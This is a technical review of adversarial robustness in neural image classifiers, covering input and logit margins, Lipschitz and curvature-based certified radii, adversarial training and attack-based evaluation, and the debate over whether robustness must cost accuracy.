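# Margin and local boundary smoothness as determinants of adversarial robustness in neural classifiers

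## Decision boundaries, adversarial perturbations and two kinds of margin

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, and a neural classifier learns to do this from labelled examples. Neural classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary photographs. But for almost any picture that such a network labels correctly, someone who knows the network can compute a change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the label wrong. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep the correct label under every change up to a stated size.

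Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, traces the modern study of adversarial perturbations to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who observed in 2013 that very small changes to an input can alter a network's predictions. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the network is roughly linear near the input. If so, tiny changes to individual pixel values can all push the output in the same direction and add up to a large shift.

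A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and an attacker succeeds by moving an input across a decision boundary. The farther the input is from the boundary, the harder this is. That distance is difficult to compute for a real network, so researchers also study how fast the network's outputs can change near the input. The more slowly they change, the farther the input must move to reach the boundary.

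### Class scores, norms and accuracy under attack

A network that chooses among ten labels computes ten class scores, or logits, and predicts the label with the highest score. Most networks then pass the logits through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results can be read as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the logits alone determine the predicted label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal.

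Nobody can write down the decision boundary of a practical deep network in closed form, so researchers look at flat slices through the input space instead. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a boundary that is relatively far from a typical image in random directions but very close in a few particular ones. Random noise therefore has to be very strong before it changes the label, and an attacker has to find one of the directions in which the boundary is close.

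Two measures of closeness are standard. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a perturbation can alter every pixel value and still be small in L-infinity if no value changes much. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. A common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in L-infinity, which allows each colour value to move by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. As Zhao grants, neither norm models human perception faithfully, but a norm and a budget together define the attacker's power precisely enough for others to repeat the test.

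Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly when an attacker may change each input within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker can leave every input unchanged, but it can be zero even when clean accuracy is high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. This result is on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes that provides much of the field's evidence.

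### Input margin, logit margin and the linear case

The word "margin" has two meanings in this literature. The input margin is the distance, in a stated norm, from an input to the nearest point of the decision boundary. The logit margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes, and computing it takes one forward pass through the network.

Input margin determines robustness. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and whose input margin is larger than ε. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also define robustness as the average distance to the boundary, which does not depend on a budget but can mislead. Suppose a classifier labels every input correctly, with half of them at an L-infinity distance of 0.001 from the boundary and half at 0.1. Its average distance is about 0.05, yet an attacker with a budget of 8/255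 (about 0.031) can fool it on half the inputs. If every input were instead at 0.04, the average would be lower, but the same attacker could not fool the classifier on any of them.

For a linear classifier the relation between the two margins is exact. Let the score gap between the true class and one rival be g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input value. A perturbation δ changes the gap by w·δ. By Hölder's inequality, the most that an attacker can take off the gap with a perturbation of Lp norm ε is ε times the Lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of the absolute values. The attacker reaches the boundary when the loss equals the gap, and therefore

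distance to the boundary = score gap ÷ dual norm of the weights.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the score gap is 1. The L2 norm of the weights is 0.01 × √3,072, about 0.554, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 1/0.554, about 1.80. The L1 norm of the weights is 0.01 × 3,072 = 30.72, so the L-infinity distance is 1/30.72, about 0.033, or a little over 8/255.

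Both numbers describe the same altered picture. Because all the weights are equally large, the smallest successful attack in either norm shifts each of the 3,072 input values by 0.033 in the harmful direction, which gives a total Euclidean distance of 1.80. Whether the picture counts as safe depends heavily on the norm. Its L2 distance from the boundary is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. An attack at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 removes 0.96 of the score gap, which is just too little to change the label, but an attack at 9/255 changes it. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 0.033 has much less effect because the shifts mostly cancel. It typically changes the score gap by about 0.02, roughly 1/55 as much as the attack does.

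The example also shows why a large logit margin alone is little evidence of robustness. Multiplying all the weights and the constant b by ten raises the score gap from 1 to 10 and, with two classes, raises the softmax probability of the true label from 0.73 to more than 0.9999. The dual norm also grows tenfold, so the boundary does not move and the attacker needs the same perturbation as before.

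With several rival classes, the one with the second-highest score need not be the one whose region is nearest. Suppose one rival's score trails the true class's by 1, and the difference between the two classes' weights has a dual norm of 0.5, so the border between them is at distance 2. Another rival trails by 1.5, but its weight difference has a dual norm of 1.5, so its border is at distance 1. The logit margin, set by the first rival, and the input margin, set by the second, are both 1 only by coincidence. In a nonlinear network, the weights no longer form a single list w, so a limit on how fast the score gap can change near the input must replace the dual norm.

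### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels. Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked inputs instead. For each training picture x with label y, and for network parameters θ, it aims at

minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

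The inner maximization gives the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimization fits parameters that withstand it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners attack the current network at every training step and train on the resulting perturbed examples. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that this can take up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training. They also report that the resulting networks have boundaries farther from most data, as the geometric account implies, and that training against perturbations bounded in one norm may not protect against those bounded in another.

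The usual attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For an L-infinity budget, it then moves every input value by a small fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a value is now more than ε from its value in the original input, the projection moves it back to that limit. PGD repeats this process, often ten to fifty times, and often from several random starts, because one failed search is poor evidence that no adversarial example exists. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from the original input, which is the best possible attack on a linear score.

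Robustness obtained in this way usually lowers clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, none later than 2024, with ordinary networks. The robust models averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks of similar design, and 7.9 points lower in the 41 cases where Bunzel had a figure for exactly the same design. Zhao gives a toy model of how this loss can arise. In it, one feature of the input almost always matches the label, while many others are only weakly related to it. A classifier that averages the weak features can be very accurate, but an L-infinity attacker can shift all of them at once and wipe out their combined signal. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the weak features, and it loses the accuracy they provided.

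### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper estimate, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. The estimate can vary widely between attacks. For one CIFAR-10 network trained by a fast method, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% robust accuracy at 8/255 under fifty steps of PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

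AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically (APGD). The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, and the fourth, Square, tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its common test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all the published robustness evaluations re-examined in a large study.

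One reason to mix attacks is gradient masking, where gradients no longer guide an attack although adversarial inputs remain close by. Rounding, hard switches or other abrupt steps inside a network can cause it. PGD then wanders or stalls, and the network looks robust even though its boundary has not moved farther away. Square needs no gradients, so disagreement between it and APGD is a warning sign. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square found nothing that APGD had missed. The paper treats this result as consistent with the absence of masking, though the result does not prove it.

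An attacker designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the particular defence. For example, if the defence contains a step that blocks gradients, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Adaptive attacks take time and are hard to standardise, so RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts. It also invites outsiders to submit stronger evaluations.

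On 2 April 2026, the best robust accuracy in the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table was 73.71% at 8/255, from a network with 93.68% clean accuracy. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues published this network in 2024 and used 300 million additional synthetic images to train it. The best entry in late 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87%, and the 2018 adversarially trained network by Aleksander Madry and colleagues is listed at 44.04%. An attacker can still change the best network's prediction from correct to incorrect on about a fifth of the test images.

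Bunzel names a different leader, MeanSparse, with 75.28% under AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse is Bartoldson's network with an added operator that suppresses small variations in its internal features. An adaptive version of APGD lowers its score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%, so RobustBench ranks it second. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.4%, after replacing the final layer of Bartoldson's network with one that compares distances to class centres. The new layer obstructs gradients, so Wang designed a special attack protocol for it. Under that protocol the unmodified network scores 74.1% rather than 73.71%, so the 76.4% is not comparable with the leaderboard's figures.

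## Why margin and local smoothness together limit the attacker

In a deep network, an upper limit on how fast the scores change near an input replaces the dual norm in the linear formula. Because of this limit, an attacker must move the input some minimum distance before another class can score highest. This distance is only a lower bound on the input margin, but it holds against every attack, known or unknown.

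### The basic bound

Suppose a network correctly assigns an input x to class c. Let f_c be the score of that class, f_j the score of a rival class j, and m the logit margin at x. If every score has a local Lipschitz constant of at most L in a ball of radius R around x, then moving the input a distance d from x within the ball changes each score by at most L × d.

The attacker gains both by lowering f_c and by raising f_j. For any perturbation δ with a norm of at most R,

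f_c(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x) − L‖δ‖ and f_j(x + δ) ≤ f_j(x) + L‖δ‖.

Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

f_c(x + δ) − f_j(x + δ) ≥ m − 2L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive while ‖δ‖ is below m/2L, so class c still leads every rival. Therefore no perturbation smaller than

min(R, m/2L)

changes the prediction. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove the same thing as a short lemma. In their version each score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, the true class leads by at least 2, and the classifier is robust up to distance r.

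With a logit margin of 4, L = 10 and R = 0.5, the bound is 4/20 = 0.2. An attacker with a budget below 0.2 must fail, but one with a budget of 0.3 might succeed. If L were 2, m/2L would be 1, but the guarantee would stop at 0.5 because L limits how fast the scores change only inside the ball of radius R.

Increasing R raises the cap, but the larger ball can also include steeper parts of the network and so raise L. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses binary search to find the R that gives the best bound.

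### Bounding the score difference or the whole score vector

The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which one perturbation lowers the leading score and raises the competing score, both at the maximum rate. This is often impossible. If the two scores tend to rise and fall together, the gap between them changes much more slowly than either score.

Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this waste by limiting the gap itself. Let h_j = f_c − f_j. The change in h_j between x and x + δ is the sum of many small changes along the straight line that joins them. By Hölder's inequality, each small step lowers h_j by at most the length of the step times the dual norm of the gradient at that point. If L_j is the largest such norm anywhere in the ball, the total fall is at most L_j‖δ‖, and the guaranteed radius is

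min(R, smallest value over all rivals j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_j).

The formula has a separate numerator and denominator for each rival, so it accounts for a rival whose score is far behind but can catch up quickly. For a linear classifier, it gives the exact distance. L_j is at most 2L, by the triangle inequality, but it can be far smaller. For example, adding the same steep function to every score can make L arbitrarily large without changing any L_j or any prediction.

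Hein and Andriushchenko's proof requires scores with continuous gradients. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so their gradient jumps at zero. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave a simpler proof that needs only the Lipschitz condition, and extended the result to ReLU networks. In their picture, the graph of the gap lies between two straight lines that start at the point (x, h_j(x)) with slopes +L_j and −L_j, so the gap cannot reach zero before the falling line does.

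*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) bounds the change in the whole score vector. A perturbation δ changes that vector by at most L‖δ‖, with both changes measured in the L2 norm. If the leading score falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖)². The margin m shrinks by a + b, which is largest when a and b are equal, and is then at most √2 L‖δ‖. The prediction is therefore guaranteed for perturbations of norm up to m/(√2 L).

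The constant is √2 rather than 2 because a single limit now covers the two scores together, whereas separate limits let each score change at the full rate. The √2 version is not better in general, because it defines L differently. The table shows three linear two-class cases, each with a logit margin of 4 and a gradient of Euclidean length 1 for each score.

| Gradients of the two scores | Limit on each score | Limit on the vector | Limit on the difference | True L2 distance |
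|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Perpendicular | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Same direction | 2 | 2 | unlimited | no boundary |

With ten classes, the vector version can also give a smaller guaranteed radius than the per-score version, because it includes changes in scores other than the two being compared. If all ten scores had the same unit gradient, the vector constant would be √10 and the guaranteed radius only 0.89.

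Mixing up the versions produces false guarantees. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines L for the whole score vector but summarises Tsuzuku and colleagues' result as a radius of m/L, without the √2. In the perpendicular case above, L is 1, so this formula gives a safe radius of 4, although the boundary is 2.83 away. The slip is in the paper's survey of earlier work; its own argument includes an extra constant in front of L.

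The size of the certified radius also depends on the norm. A perturbation that changes each of n input values by at most ε has an L2 norm of at most ε√n, so an L2 radius divided by √n is a valid L-infinity radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median L2 radius of 1.02 for one specially trained network on images of 28 by 28 pixels. Dividing by 28 gives an L-infinity radius of only 0.036.

### Multiplying the scores

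Multiplying every score in the worked example by 10 raises the logit margin from 4 to 40 and L from 10 to 100, so the guaranteed radius is still 40/200, or 0.2. As with the linear classifier, scaling the scores makes the network more confident without making it more robust.

Ordinary training usually minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. This loss keeps falling as the true label's score rises further above the others, so a network can lower it just by scaling up scores that are already in the right order.

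Limiting the slope alone fails for the same reason. Dividing every score by 10 cuts L to 1, but it also cuts the logit margin to 0.4, so the distance to the boundary doesn't change. Tsuzuku and colleagues report a practical case. Some training methods restrain the weights of a network's layers to keep L small, but many networks also use batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers, and this rescaling cancelled the restraint. Only the ratio of logit margin to slope is informative about distance. It also has the right units, since dividing a score by score per unit of input gives a length in input space.

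### How far the bound can fall short

The proof treats every slope along the attacker's path as if it were the steepest in the ball and pointed straight at the boundary. Both assumptions can be false. Suppose a classifier takes a single input value, and its score gap at the input is 4. To the left, the gap falls by 1 per unit of distance, so the boundary is 4 away. To the right, the gap rises at a slope of 100 for a short stretch and then stays level. The Lipschitz constant L_j measures steepness regardless of direction, and every ball around the input includes part of the rise, so L_j is 100 and the guaranteed radius is 0.04, a hundredth of the true distance.

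A large logit margin relative to slope is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a high Lipschitz constant does not show that a classifier is easy to fool. An adversarial example does, however, give a lower bound on the slope. If an attack closes a score gap of 4 within a distance of 0.05, the gap's slope must be at least 80 somewhere between the original and perturbed inputs.

Even a gap that falls all the way to the boundary can give a loose bound. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) illustrates a related point with the function tanh, which rises steeply through 0 and levels off towards 1. Suppose tanh(x) is the score gap of a one-input classifier and the input is x = 2. The gap there is 0.964, and the boundary, at 0, is 2 away. The steepest slope anywhere is 1, so a global Lipschitz constant guarantees a radius of 0.96.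 The best ball around the input leaves out the steepest part of the curve, so the Lipschitz constant within it is smaller and guarantees the ball's full radius of 1.38.

Entesari and colleagues improve the guarantee with an "anchored" Lipschitz constant. An ordinary Lipschitz constant bounds the slope between every pair of points, but an input's robustness depends only on pairs that include that input. For tanh at x = 2, the anchored constant is below 0.582 even with no limit on how far away the other point is, which guarantees a robustness radius of 1.66.

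If the score gap is x instead of tanh(x), the classifier makes the same prediction at every input, but the slope is now 1 everywhere and the bound is exact, at 2. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the bound. Stretching some values of the gap more than others can change it without moving the boundary, so the bound depends on how the scores vary across inputs as well as on where the decision changes.

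A worse problem is that nobody can compute L exactly for real networks. A fast method is to multiply the constants of the layers, as Christian Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Otherwise it is too high, and small errors compound across layers. If each layer adds a 20% overestimate, the bound for a twenty-layer network is too high by a factor of about 38.

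Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of slack in the certified radius of a small, ordinarily trained network. They estimated that their computed limit on the slope was 39.9 times the true global Lipschitz constant, and that the global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. The smallest adversarial perturbation they found was a further 1.82 times the radius implied by the local constant. These three factors multiply to about 82. This is consistent with the medians, which were 0.012 for the certified radius and 0.97 for the perturbations found by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary crossing.

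These are estimates, because the "true" constants are the largest slopes that a search found, and DeepFool may have missed closer adversarial examples. Still, most of the slack in this network came from computing the constant, and the argument accounted for less than a factor of two. For an adversarially trained network, the argument accounted for a larger factor, above 2.4. After training that rewards margin relative to the computed constant, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

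Hein and Andriushchenko found a larger advantage for local constants. In networks with one hidden layer, local guarantees were on average between 1.4 and almost 8 times as large as global ones, depending on the dataset and the training method. Both constants were computed upper limits, so this advantage also reflects how loose each limit is. Apart from these measurements, they prefer local constants because a good robust classifier would have nearly level scores within each class and sharp transitions between classes, and a global constant would reflect only the transitions. Local constants remain hard to compute for standard pretrained networks, and Zhang and colleagues still call the available numerical bounds "vacuous".

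### Slowly changing scores and gently bending boundaries

A "smooth" classifier can mean one whose scores change slowly or one whose decision boundary bends little, and these properties are independent. A linear classifier has a flat boundary however steep its scores are. Conversely, if the score gap between two classes is defined as the distance to a jagged boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, it never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, however sharp the boundary's corners are. The margin-Lipschitz bound is exact for this classifier, as it is for the linear one, so a jagged boundary makes an input vulnerable only where it passes close to that input.

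The rate at which the gradient of the score gap changes from place to place connects the two meanings. Let K be an upper limit on the change in the gradient per unit of distance. In the L2 norm, K limits the size of the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, wherever it exists. At a boundary point where the gradient has length s, the boundary's curvature is at most K/s. With K = 4 and s = 1, the boundary bends no more sharply than a circle of radius 1/4. Even a small K allows a sharp bend where the gradient is very short.

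Many papers study the curvature of the training loss rather than the curvature of the decision boundary. A linear classifier has linear scores and a flat boundary, but its loss is curved because the softmax and the logarithm are nonlinear. In practice, the loss, the scores and the boundary often have low curvature together, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

### The second-order bound

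The slope at the input can be a poor guide to the slope farther away. The slope of tanh at x = 2 is only 0.071, so extending it in a straight line would put the boundary 13.6 away, when the actual distance is 2. A limit on how fast the gradient changes prevents this mistake.

Consider one rival class, and let g be the dual norm of the gradient of the score gap at the input. At distance t from the input, the gap can fall at a rate of at most g + Kt. Adding up these rates over a perturbation of size r shows that the gap falls by at most gr + Kr²/2. The attacker must remove the whole gap m, so a successful perturbation satisfies

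gr + Kr²/2 ≥ m.

Solving the quadratic gives

r ≥ (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K.

With several rival classes, each has its own m, g and K, and the guaranteed radius is the smallest of the resulting bounds. For m = g = 1, the bound approaches 1 as K tends to 0, which matches the linear case, m/g. At K = 4 the bound is (−1 + 3)/4 = 0.5, and at K = 24 it is (−1 + 7)/24 = 0.25. For large K it shrinks roughly as √(2m/K), so halving it again takes about four times the curvature.

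Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived this formula for the training loss by assuming that the loss is approximately quadratic near the input, so for a real network it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proved a limit on the Hessian of a deep network and used it to certify inputs. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, proved a version that limits the curvature only inside a ball of radius R. Its guarantee is the smaller of R and m/(g + RK/2), with R chosen to make that value as large as possible. If K does not depend on R, this gives the quadratic formula above. Entesari and colleagues later gave the closed form for any Lp norm and a method for computing K layer by layer.

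The second-order bound can guarantee a larger radius than the first-order one, even with a global K. The gradient of tanh changes by at most 0.77 per unit of distance, so for the input at x = 2 the second-order bound guarantees a radius of 1.49, compared with 0.96 from the global Lipschitz constant. Entesari and colleagues prove that the second-order radius is at least as large whenever K is small enough relative to the logit margin and the gradient. If K is large, the Lipschitz bound may give the larger radius. Both bounds are valid, so one can use whichever radius is larger.

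The formula requires activation functions whose slopes change gradually, so it does not cover ReLU networks. A ReLU network's scores are made of linear pieces, and the slope jumps where the pieces meet, so no finite K bounds its curvature. The Hessian is zero almost everywhere, but setting K = 0 would ignore these jumps and return the linear answer m/g.

A small gradient at the input is therefore weak evidence of robustness. If g is 0 and the logit margin is 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.71 with K = 4 but only 0.07 with K = 400. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) describes this case as gradient masking. The network resists very small perturbations, but the slope then grows, so slightly larger ones succeed.

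The same paper calls low curvature "necessary" for L2 robustness, which is more than the mathematics supports. K limits bending in either direction, but only bending towards zero helps the attacker. For a classifier with one input, let t be the change in that input, and compare the score gaps 1 − t − 2t² and 1 − t + 2t². Both have m = 1, g = 1 and K = 4. The first bends downward and reaches zero at t = 0.5, the smallest distance the bound allows, while the second bends upward and never falls below 0.875, so its classifier has no boundary.

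A small K also limits how far away the boundary can be. Entesari and colleagues prove that an adversarial example must exist within a distance of (g − √(g² − 2Km))/K if 2Km ≤ g². For m = g = 1 and K = 0.25, the distance to the boundary is between 0.90 and 1.17. At K = 4, the condition fails and there is no upper limit, as the gap that bends upward shows.

They tested both formulas on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network that they had trained with a penalty on computed curvature. Its clean accuracy was 56.19%. At an L2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, they certified 47.16% of the test images as correct and robust, and 48.46% were still classified correctly under a PGD attack. The true robust accuracy must lie between those figures. The proofs that an adversarial example exists gave a ceiling of 49.74%, which is looser than the one from PGD. For a network of the same design trained without the penalty,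 they report a clean accuracy of 61.89% and a certified accuracy of zero at the same budget.

All these guarantees ensure only that the prediction stays constant, so a misclassified input can have a large certified radius around its wrong label. A network that gives every input the same scores has L = 0 and its prediction never changes, which is why Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that demanding too large a radius in training leads to a constant function. A useful classifier has to change its prediction somewhere between examples of different classes. If two such examples are a distance d apart and the network labels both correctly, their guaranteed radii cannot add up to more than d.

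## How far apart the classes lie in the data

The distance between classes limits how robust an accurate classifier can be. If a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat differed by at most 16/255 in every colour value, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 could turn both into the same picture. A classifier gives that picture only one label, so it would be wrong about either the dog or the cat. Researchers disagree about whether real classes are far enough apart to avoid such conflicts, and so about whether a classifier has to lose accuracy to become robust.

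### Distances between classes in four image datasets

Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. Balls of radius r around two such examples then never overlap. For robustness at budget ε, r should be larger than ε, so examples of different classes should be more than 2ε apart.

The L-infinity measurements cover four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from part of ImageNet, grouped into nine classes). For each training image and each test image, the distance was measured to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances.

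| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Training image to training image | Test image to training image | Half the smaller distance ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

These minima leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples: two copies of one picture, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another picture that is clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside three pictures that each appear under two labels and two other very noisy examples. With the duplicates left in, both datasets would have a class separation of zero.

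### Why separation implies that a robust classifier exists

For any r-separated distribution, Yang and colleagues prove that some classifier is perfectly accurate and also robust up to distance r. Let D_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that class i can produce, and let the score of class i be

s_i(x) = −D_i(x)/r.

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, which is the nearest class. (The paper omits the minus sign and picks the lowest score.)

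By the triangle inequality, moving an input by a distance d changes each D_i by at most d, so every score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An input from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class, so its logit margin is at least 2. Putting m = 2 and L = 1/r into the bound m/2L gives a guaranteed radius of r.

If CIFAR-10's true class separation were 0.212, r would be 0.106. An attack at 8/255 could then change each score by at most 0.30, and the logit margin would stay above 1.4. From this result and their measurements, Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy in image classification is "not intrinsic" and attribute it to current training methods.

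### From a sample to the whole distribution

The proof uses the distance from an input to the nearest image that a class could produce, which nobody can measure. When only the training images are available, the classifier becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new test image is no longer at distance zero from its own class. The bound then covers a test image only if the nearest training image of its own class is closer than the nearest one of any other class by more than twice the perturbation budget.

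A control experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that few CIFAR-10 images meet this condition. They gave every image a random label and measured the distances again. With ten classes, nine in ten images have a different random label from any given image, so the nearest image with a different random label is usually the nearest image overall. It was 0.475 away from a test image on average, compared with 0.479 for the nearest training image of a different true class. Both averages are well above twice the budget, which is about 0.063.

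The same control shows that the minimum distance can be large even when the labels are meaningless. With random labels, the smallest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images in different classes was 0.125, about four times the budget. The existence theorem therefore guarantees a robust classifier for this sample too, although no one could learn to predict random labels on new images. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values, which is enough to put them far apart in L-infinity. Real labels increased the minimum to 0.212, so the classes have some structure in pixel space, but most of that distance is present even with random labels.

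Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions while their measurements concern samples. They argue that any close pairs of images are rare enough not to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible there. To demonstrate this, they trained standard networks with access to the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at 0.031. Such a network can therefore represent a robust classifier for those images, but the same kind of training without the test images gave 41.75% accuracy under attack.

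### The argument for an unavoidable tradeoff

Early evidence for a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness came from comparing existing networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) examined 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations tended to fool the more accurate ones. In its fitted curve for L-infinity, the size of the perturbation roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. This correlation can't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable, because better training might produce a network that is both accurate and robust.

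Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution on which no training method can avoid a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. It formalizes the earlier toy model with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

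With d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, about 0.108, can shift every weak feature from mean ηy to mean −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the averaging classifier is almost always wrong.

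This tradeoff applies to every classifier. Consider inputs whose first feature is +1 while their weak features look like those of class −1. In clean data, such inputs come from class −1 when the first feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of that class. Under attack, they also come from class +1 when the first feature is right, which happens for 95% of that class. No classifier can distinguish the two cases. Answering +1 raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and the gain is at most 19 times the loss. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

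More data would not remove the limit, which applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full training sets.

Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not r-separated for any positive r. A Gaussian can produce any value, so inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close. The theorem also applies only if the perturbation budget is large enough to move one class's average onto the other's. Yang and colleagues argue that the example does not describe real images, because real images are separated and real budgets are small.

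This correctly identifies where the theorems differ, but the measured distances cannot show which of them applies to real images. In a space with thousands of dimensions, sampled points can be far apart even where the classes overlap. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 3,072 weak features each. The L-infinity distance between two examples is the largest of more than 3,000 random differences, so almost certainly no two examples of opposite classes would be closer than 3. Half of that distance is about 14 times the attacker's budget, so the sample would look much better separated than CIFAR-10 does. Yet a 99% accurate classifier for that distribution cannot have more than 19% robust accuracy.

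### Limits from pairing and from high-dimensional geometry

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) counts how many pairs of examples an attacker can confuse, rather than considering only the closest pair. As in the dog-and-cat conflict described above, if an attacker can make two examples of different classes indistinguishable, any classifier gets at most one of them right. Suppose each class has 100 examples, and 30 from one class can be paired with 30 from the other so that the examples in each pair are within 2ε of each other. Any classifier must then get at least 30 of the 200 examples wrong under attack. Optimal transport, the mathematics of optimally matching one distribution to another, finds the pairing that gives the highest lower bound on errors. This bound is exact if any classifier is allowed.

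Yang and colleagues report that work of this kind found a minimum error of zero on standard datasets at the usual budgets, and they count this as further evidence against an inevitable tradeoff. But the calculation always returns zero for a sample with no pair closer than 2ε, so in that case it adds little to the distance measurements. It would also return zero for the 50,000 examples in the previous section.

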